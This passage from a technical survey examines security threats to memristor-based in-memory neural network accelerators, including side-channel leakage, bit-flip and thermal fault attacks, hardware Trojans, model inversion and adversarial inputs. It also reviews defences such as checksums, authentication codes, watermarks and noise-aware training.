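Sapui and Tahoori balanced the ADC by duplicating its comparators and swapping the inputs of the copies, so that each copy's activity offsets the original's. They then found no leakage in a million simulated traces. The method increased power by 50.25%, compared with 100% for duplicating the whole in-memory computing circuit. By contrast, the decoders for complement encoding added less than 0.1% to the power of the simulated systems. The baselines differ, but protection against power analysis could use far more energy than the mapping itself.

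A million traces is also a modest test for a chip that a thief can keep. At 1,000 queries a second, collecting them takes about 17 minutes. Sapui estimates the number of traces an attack needs as

N ≈ z² / ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the attacker's predictions and the traces, and z sets the confidence. With z = 4, a correlation of 0.05 requires 6,400 traces and a correlation of 0.01 requires 160,000. A countermeasure that halves the correlation therefore only makes the attacker collect four times as many traces.

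Designers of encryption hardware can limit the number of useful traces by changing the key often, but changing a crossbar's mapping key requires rewriting the cells. A simpler option might be to process the batches of rows in a random order for each computation, since the chip can add their partial sums in any order. With 16 batches, an attacker would no longer know which batch produced which part of the trace. This would help less against an attacker who switches on a single row, because only one batch would give a nonzero result.

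*Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* suggests hiding the architecture with random delays, fake inputs, extra ADC conversions and dummy conductances in unused columns. Sapui and Tahoori warn that such measures can double both delay and power.

A designer can check for leakage with Welch's t-test, which compares two sets of traces, such as one with a fixed input and one with random inputs:

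t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average power at one moment, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of traces in each set. Engineers usually treat a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a leak. If the averages differ by 0.1 milliwatts and the standard deviation is 2 milliwatts, the test needs about 16,200 traces in each set to reach that threshold. A test that stops at 5,000 traces would probably miss the leak. Balancing the ADCs doesn't hide the activity of a protected chip's decoders or reordering circuits, so the designer should also test those separately.

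### Copying the network through its answers

As explained earlier, secure weight mapping can't stop someone with a working chip from training an imitation on its answers.

Returning only the winning class instead of a score for every class gives the attacker less information per query. Exact mathematical extraction is a smaller concern on these chips. Qaiss and colleagues say that such attacks need high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and relatively small or simple networks. An attacker can train an imitation of the network without meeting these requirements.

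One defence makes the weights degrade with use. Lillis and colleagues describe an "obsolescence effect", in which repeated read pulses gradually change a memristor's resistance. Yang and colleagues proposed using this effect to stop an attacker from collecting enough correct answers to train a copy. Authorised users have their chips' weights refreshed, while unauthorised users get steadily worse answers. SCANet, a later proposal, uses magnetic cells that flip at random because of heat, so the weights degrade even when nobody queries the chip.

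The refreshes are a drawback of this defence. If each inference lowers the conductance of the cells it uses by one part in 100,000, those cells lose about 10% after 10,000 inferences, which takes less than six minutes at 30 inferences a second. Refreshing the weights at that point each time would mean about 260 writes a day, or 500,000 write cycles in a little over five years. Lillis and colleagues also list extra energy use, delays and downtime among the drawbacks.

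The chip also needs an undamaged copy of the weights for each refresh. If that copy is on the device, the owner has to protect it too. If it is on a server, the device has to connect to it regularly.

More importantly, the defence fails against an authorised user, because a customer who has paid for the chip gets refreshed weights and can keep collecting correct answers indefinitely. Weight decay therefore makes sense for a captured military device that nobody will refresh, but not for a consumer product. The model's owner could limit a consumer product's refreshes to a rate that suits normal use, but a patient attacker could still spread the queries over several months or chips.

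### Reconstructing training data

A thief who obtains the weights can use model inversion to reconstruct what the training data looked like. In their October 2026 simulations of spiking networks, Sorrentino and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the trained weights but couldn't measure the chip's actual conductances. The attacker's inability to measure them gave little protection. For one handwritten digit, the reconstruction had a similarity to a real example of 0.368 using the software network and 0.360 using a simulation of the same network on memristors.

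At each step, the attack averages over many simulations of the device variation. In a separate test, this averaging raised the similarity from 0.296 to 0.323 but took about 12 times as long. The table shows how different hardware faults affected the results for handwritten digits.

| Condition | Accuracy | Similarity of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Memristor network without added faults | 95.9% | 0.328 |
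| Conductance drift | 95.6% | 0.351 |
| Errors in weight bits | 73.0% | 0.406 |
| Random noise in weights | 78.9% | 0.211 |
| Shifted firing threshold | 70.2% | 0.498 |
| Missing pulses | 70.2% | 0.328 |

Missing pulses reduced accuracy as much as the shifted threshold did, but left the similarity unchanged. Drift increased the similarity slightly and barely affected accuracy, so an owner who tests only a new chip could underestimate the leakage. Random noise in the weights protected against leakage but lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points.

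The networks were small, and the similarity scores compare each reconstruction with the nearest test image of the same class, not with a training image. However, if a class contains only one person's face, reconstructing a typical image of that class may still be a serious breach of privacy.

Complement encoding should hinder this attack if the attacker has only the encoded weights, because the wrong signs would push the reconstruction in the wrong direction. But Sorrentino and colleagues also mention black-box attacks that run the inversion on a substitute network. An attacker could train such a substitute on the protected chip's outputs.

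## Check whether the weights can be altered

Hiding the weights doesn't stop an attacker from changing them. A chip with secure weight mapping decodes whatever values its cells hold and runs the resulting network, even if the owner didn't store those values. An attacker who can't work out any of the true weights may still be able to ruin the network's accuracy, and one who knows more could make it fail only on chosen inputs.

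### How much damage one wrong bit does

The damage depends mostly on which bit changes. Suppose a chip uses 8-bit weights and an offset of 128, so it stores a weight of 5 as 133. The table shows the effect of flipping one bit of that value when the row's input is 3.

| Bit that flips | Stored value | Signed weight | Change in the column's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133 (10000101) | 5 | 0 |
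| Bottom | 132 (10000100) | 4 | −3 |
| Second from top | 197 (11000101) | 69 | +192 |
| Top | 5 (00000101) | −123 | −384 |

Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes its value 128 times as much as flipping the bottom bit. A single fault can do more harm if each cell stores two bits. Each step in the top cell then changes the weight by 64, so a change from 0 to 3 adds 192.

Where a fault occurs in the network also matters. *ARMOR-IMC* (Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi, 2026) simulates a three-layer digit classifier on magnetic cells, assuming that an insider in the supply chain has altered the manufacturing process to make the cells unreliable. The network's accuracy fell from 69% without faults to 66.25% with 5% of its bits flipped and 23.25% with 25% flipped.

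They then confined the faults to one 32 × 32 block of cells at a time. In the first layer, accuracy stayed at about 61% even at high fault rates. In the last layer, flipping 90% of the bits in a block reduced accuracy to 17%. Much of this difference comes from the layers' sizes, because a block holds about 2% of the first layer's weights but up to 38% of the last layer's. Moving the most important weights to more reliable cells raised accuracy from 17% to 34%, still far too low for a useful product.

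### Disturbing cells by writing to their neighbours

An attacker may be able to change a cell without writing to it. Rowhammer, an attack on ordinary DRAM, flips bits by repeatedly accessing the rows beside them. *NeuroHammer* (Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar, heat-based attack on resistive RAM.

The attacker repeatedly sends write pulses through one cell, which heats its conducting path and warms the cells around it. Neighbours in the same row or column also receive half the write voltage, as part of a standard scheme for limiting stray currents. This is normally too little to switch a cell, but a warm cell switches more easily and eventually flips.

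Staudigl and colleagues simulated this attack on a 5 × 5 crossbar of hafnium oxide cells. It needed fewer pulses when the pulses were longer, the surroundings were warmer or the cells were closer together, so the danger grows as manufacturers pack cells more tightly. They had not yet tried the attack on a physical crossbar, and the simulated one had no transistors to isolate its cells. In a 2025 follow-up, *It's Getting Hot in Here*, Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues found in simulation that the attack also works with one transistor per cell.

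The half-voltage can alter weights even without heat from a neighbouring cell. Joardar and Chakrabarty, in *Attacking ReRAM-based Architectures using Repeated Writes*, simulated a 128 × 128 crossbar without transistors, where every write to one row puts half the write voltage on all the others. Four milliseconds of repeated writes changed the resistance of the other cells by a factor of up to 3.5. If a cell's resistance rose that much, a stored value of 12 would read as about 3. The affected cells can be anywhere in the crossbar, so leaving empty rows around important weights wouldn't protect them.

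Joardar and Chakrabarty consider earlier Rowhammer-style attacks on resistive RAM impractical because they need temperatures above 100 °C, which could damage the chip first. However, most of NeuroHammer's simulations had surroundings at only 300 kelvin (27 °C), and the heat came from the hammered cell itself. Measurements on a real array would show how hot the neighbouring cells get.

Both attacks require permission to write to some cells in the victim's crossbar. A customer who can only run a finished network doesn't have that permission, since running the network uses the lower read voltage. The risk is greater if the chip also uses its crossbars as ordinary memory. Semiconductor Engineering's *NeuroHammer Attacks on ReRAM-Based Memories* describes a system simulation in which flipping one bit in a processor's cache revealed a secret signing key. A designer can remove most of the risk by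 never letting two users write to the same crossbar and by limiting how often the chip accepts writes.

### Heating a shared chip

An attacker who shares an accelerator with the victim can disturb the output of the victim's crossbars without writing to them. *PHANTOM* (Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one customer of a shared resistive RAM accelerator runs a network designed to use as much power as possible. The heat spreads to tiles that hold another customer's network and lowers the conductance of their cells. The stored weights aren't rewritten, but the column currents are wrong while the chip is hot.

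A cell's power use is V²G, where V is its input voltage and G is its conductance, so the attacker wants large inputs and large weights. Sending the brightest possible picture to an ordinary network had no measurable effect, because later layers still received ordinary inputs. Setting every weight and every layer's inputs to the maximum worked best. The table shows the simulated results for CIFAR-10 when the attacker controlled 80% of the tiles on an unstacked chip.

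| Victim's network | Tiles on the chip | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8 | 70 | 85.90% | 81.61% |
| ResNet-18 | 205 | 93.14% | 54.57% |
| DenseNet-40 | 340 | 86.92% | 17.76% |

VGG-8 lost the least accuracy because its simulated chip was small, so the attacker had fewer tiles to heat. Checking customers' weights for suspicious values would not be enough to stop the attack. In one version, the weights looked normal and a custom function between the layers kept the inputs high. This version still lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points and DenseNet-40's by more than 60.

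Bommana and colleagues checked their temperature model against a real 32 × 32 crossbar. Between 300 and 400 kelvin, the ratio of the cells' high to low conductance fell by 40%, close to the 50% in the model. But in the model, only the high state changes, losing half its conductance. On the chip, the high state fell by only 21%, from 190 to 150 nanosiemens, and the low state rose from 15 to 20. High-conductance cells carry most of the current, so the simulated accuracy losses are probably too large for cells like these.

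Their defence uses digital circuits, which heat doesn't affect, for calculations with the most important 10% of weights. In most cases this restored accuracy to within one or two percentage points of the original and used about 6% more energy, but it failed for DenseNet-40 when the attacker had 80% of the tiles. They recommend temperature sensors that raise an alarm when the temperature rises by 25 kelvin, because the defence works reliably up to that point. A provider should also avoid surrounding one customer's tiles with another's.

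This defence is hard to combine with secure weight mapping. It sets the chosen cells to zero and keeps their real values in a separate memory, which the owner would have to encrypt because a thief who reads it gets the network's most important weights.

### Circuits planted before the chip is sold

A hardware Trojan is a small hidden circuit that stays inactive until a chosen event triggers it. Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues designed one for memristor accelerators and tested it in simulation (*Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*). A particular pattern of pixels in the input triggers the Trojan, which then diverts the current from selected columns so that their ADCs receive none.

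Wu and colleagues used the Trojan to steal weights. It silences all but one ADC, which makes the remaining ADC's activity easy to see in the chip's power use. They recovered over 90% of the weights of a small digit classifier this way. The same circuit would corrupt the network's answers, because the silenced neurons no longer contribute. Wu and colleagues didn't test it as sabotage, though they cite an earlier design by Rajamanikkam and colleagues that lowers accuracy.

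Loading the weights in a trusted facility doesn't remove a Trojan that is already in the chip, and ordinary testing is unlikely to trigger one. If the trigger requires 20 independent black-or-white pixels to have particular values, random pictures would set it off about once in a million tries. Wu and colleagues expect careful reviewers to notice a Trojan in the design's source code, but an attacker could instead add it to empty space in the finished layout, or at the factory. An owner worried about this needs to compare sample chips with the approved layout.

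An attacker with a working write command needs no such preparation and can replace the whole network or install a backdoor by altering a few weights. A chip that accepts updates should therefore check each update's digital signature before writing it, and reject old versions as well as forged ones.

### What secure weight mapping changes

No one appears to have tested how deliberate faults affect a crossbar with secure weight mapping, so the effects described here are inferred from how the schemes work.

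Complement encoding makes it harder to set a weight to a chosen value. Suppose an attacker wants a weight of 100 and writes 228, which represents 100 in an unencoded column. If the column is encoded, the chip decodes 228 to 255 − 228 = 27, which represents −101. An attacker who has to guess the key bits of 20 blocks gets every sign right about once in a million attempts. Shuffling also makes it harder to set a chosen weight, because the attacker doesn't know which input a stored weight belongs to.

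Neither method protects against simple sabotage. Flipping a bit of an encoded value flips the same bit of the true value. In the example above, 133 is encoded as 122. Flipping the top bit of 122 gives 250, which the chip decodes to 5, the same result as flipping the top bit of 133. An attacker without the key can also delete a connection by setting its stored value to 127 or 128, which represents a weight close to zero whether or not the column is encoded.

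The key is a new target. As noted earlier, one wrong key bit in complement encoding negates a whole block of a column.

One wrong key bit flips the signs of a block of 32 weights. If the weights have a typical size of 20 and every input is 1, the column's total changes by about 2 × 20 × √32 = 226. Flipping the top bit of a single weight changes it by 128, so one wrong key bit is roughly as harmful as two wrong top bits, which a large network may tolerate. The greater danger is that the key is small and stored in one place. About 2,000 key bits control the signs of 65,536 weights, so a fault that corrupts one small memory can ruin a whole crossbar.

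In a Benes network, one wrong switch setting swaps the inputs of two rows. On a crossbar with 256 columns, this gives 512 weights the wrong input. If all the layers share one key, the error recurs in every layer.

Stored keys are a realistic target. Sapui used nanosecond voltage glitches to corrupt encryption keys as a real magnetic memory chip was writing them. The wrong bits stayed in the memory, which let Sapui recover the full AES key from fewer than 20 pairs of encrypted messages. An attacker has little chance to do this if the owner writes the mapping key once in the factory, but many chances if the chip writes its key to such memory at every start. Sapui's countermeasures include keeping two copies with error-correcting codes, reading each copy back after writing, varying the moment of the write, and blocking writes when the supply voltage is abnormal.

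Complement encoding can also change how heat affects the results. Suppose heat lowers every current by 10%. The plain column then gives 35.1 instead of 39, and the encoded column gives 45.9 instead of 51. If digital logic supplies the sum of the inputs, the decoder computes 90 − 45.9 = 44.1. Subtracting the offset of 48 leaves −12.9 for the plain column and −3.9 for the encoded one, where both should be −9. Taking the sum from a spare column in the same crossbar removes the difference between them, because that column's current also falls by 10% and both results become −8.1. A designer who sums the inputs digitally to avoid errors in the spare column should therefore test the chip at high temperature.

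### Detecting changes with checksums

A checksum column stores the sum of the weights in each row. *Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations* (2024) describes how digital logic adds up the totals of the ordinary columns after each multiplication and compares the result with the checksum column's total.

For the 4 × 4 matrix from the shuffling examples, the checksum column stores 26, 25, 26 and 43. With the usual inputs of 2, 1, 3 and 4, it gives 327, which matches the sum of the four column totals. If a fault changes the 5 in the fourth row to 13, the first column's total rises from 59 to 91 and the sum becomes 359. The mismatch reveals the fault but not its column. To narrow down the location, the same paper adds a spare processing element that stores sums across matching columns of different crossbars.

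*Online Soft Error Tolerance in ReRAM Crossbars for Deep Learning Accelerators* (Khezeli, Zarandi and Cheshmikhani, 2024) combines a test input with error-correcting codes so that the chip can find and correct faulty columns while in use. The paper reports accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 close to that achieved without faults.

On an analogue chip the two sums rarely match exactly. If each of 256 column readings has an independent error of half a unit, their sum has an error of about 8 units. An alarm set at three times that error would miss any fault that changes the total by less than 24 units. It would detect the flipped top bit in the first table but not the flipped bottom bit. An attacker can try to keep changes below the threshold. Lillis and colleagues cite a call for new ways to distinguish malicious errors from the ordinary inaccuracy of approximate computing.

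Checksums like these are designed to catch accidental errors. Someone who can write to the cells can change the 5 to 13 and the row's checksum from 43 to 51, and the totals will agree again. Stopping this requires a check value that nobody can calculate without a secret key. *SANAI* (2026) embeds keyed parity bits in a network's weights to counter bit-flip attacks, but it describes its key as lightweight access control and does not claim a cryptographic guarantee.

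A checksum can also reveal the mapping key. Suppose columns A and C of the 4 × 4 matrix are encoded, so the first row holds 12, 9, 15 and 14 instead of 3, 9, 0 and 14. If the checksum column stores the true sum, 26, a thief can try all 16 combinations of plain and encoded columns. Only one adds up to 26, so a single row reveals all four key bits. A larger crossbar would take more rows and more computation, but each row gives the thief another sum to test combinations against.

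The owner can avoid this leak by calculating the checksums from the encoded values and comparing the totals before they reach the decoders. This check does not test whether the key is correct, so the key needs a separate check.

### Reading the cells back

The chip can also read its cells at regular intervals and compare them with the values the owner stored. As calculated earlier, reading one 256-row crossbar that shares 16 ADCs takes 4,096 rounds of conversion, so a device could run this check each time it starts or when it is idle, as long as the readings stay inside the chip.

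The owner can detect changes to the weights with a message authentication code, a short value calculated from the data and a secret key. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. This avoids keeping a second copy of the weights for comparison, which would double what the owner has to protect. The chip has to round each reading to the nearest valid level before calculating the code, because conductances drift and a single misread level would cause a false alarm.

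Rounding, or accepting any value within a tolerance, also hides small changes, and these can add up. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) search for the most harmful combination of errors that keeps every weight within the limits write-verify enforces. The worst case pushed the error rate of representative networks towards 100%, and nothing in 100,000 random trials came close. The paper is about safety, and such a combination is extremely unlikely to occur by chance. But an attacker with the true weights and precise control over writing could create one, and every cell would still pass inspection.

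An owner can catch this kind of sabotage by running labelled test inputs and watching for a drop in accuracy. That test would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't among the inputs. The owner therefore needs to use cell readings and accuracy tests together.

### Proving ownership with watermark columns

Rahman and Burleson add two columns to the crossbar that hold a fixed pattern instead of weights. During normal operation, the chip or its owner checks that these columns produce the expected currents. The columns can be anywhere in the array, and dummy activity makes them look like ordinary ones.

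If a counterfeiter copies every cell to another chip, the copy includes the pattern, which helps the owner prove the theft. The owner needs to have registered the pattern beforehand, for example with a third party, because otherwise anyone could pick a column and call it their watermark. But the columns don't affect the network's output, so a thief who identifies them can leave them out without reducing accuracy. They also disappear if the thief runs the weights in software.

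Rahman and Burleson describe the watermark columns as resistant to tampering but report no attempt to find, remove or forge the watermark. Changing a weight in another column leaves the watermark columns' ideal currents the same, so they could reveal that someone has rewritten the whole array but would not detect an edit to a few weights in other columns.

### Inputs designed to fool the network

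An attacker can also cause wrong answers without changing the chip, by using adversarial examples. Simulations in 2020 suggested that analogue hardware weakens them. *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* found that crossbar imperfections made networks over 10–20% more robust than their software versions. *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found a similar benefit, but it also found that attackers who knew the hardware could make stronger adversarial examples.

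*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) describes the first test on a real chip, which came from IBM. The researchers ran a CIFAR-10 classifier on a phase-change memory chip and used three attacks, one that follows the network's gradients and two that need only its outputs. To compare the hardware fairly, they counted only pictures that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

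When the attacker designed the inputs on a software model of the chip, all three attacks succeeded less often on the real chip than on a digital accelerator or in software. Part of the improvement came from training the network with simulated noise, which helped even in software, and the rest came from the chip's own noise. But the chip was also less accurate on ordinary pictures, at 84.31%, about four percentage points below the software version.

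Lammie and colleagues then gave the attacker full access to the chip. The attacker records the inputs and outputs of each layer, calculates the weights that best fit them, and uses those weights to find the gradients. The resulting inputs fooled the chip more often than those designed on the software model, but they still worked less well than the equivalent attack on the digital accelerator. An input made this way is also specific to one chip, which makes it less useful against a whole product line.

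At the same loss of accuracy, noise added to the column outputs gave more protection than noise in the weights. It made no difference whether the noise changed with every calculation or stayed fixed after programming. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as manufacturers make devices more precise, so a result from one generation of chips may not apply to the next.

Training is a more dependable way to keep some of the benefit. In *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024) found that training with device imperfections significantly improved robustness, even when the designer had limited knowledge of which imperfections the finished chip would have. But Li, Lv and colleagues (2022) present a method that attackers can use to design more effective misleading inputs by exploiting variation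 in resistive RAM.

Secure weight mapping does little to stop an attacker who can query a working chip. With the right key, the protected chip calculates the same function as the unprotected one, so an input that fools one should usually fool the other. The mapping can hide the true weights an attacker would use to calculate gradients, but two of the three attacks on the IBM chip didn't need those weights.
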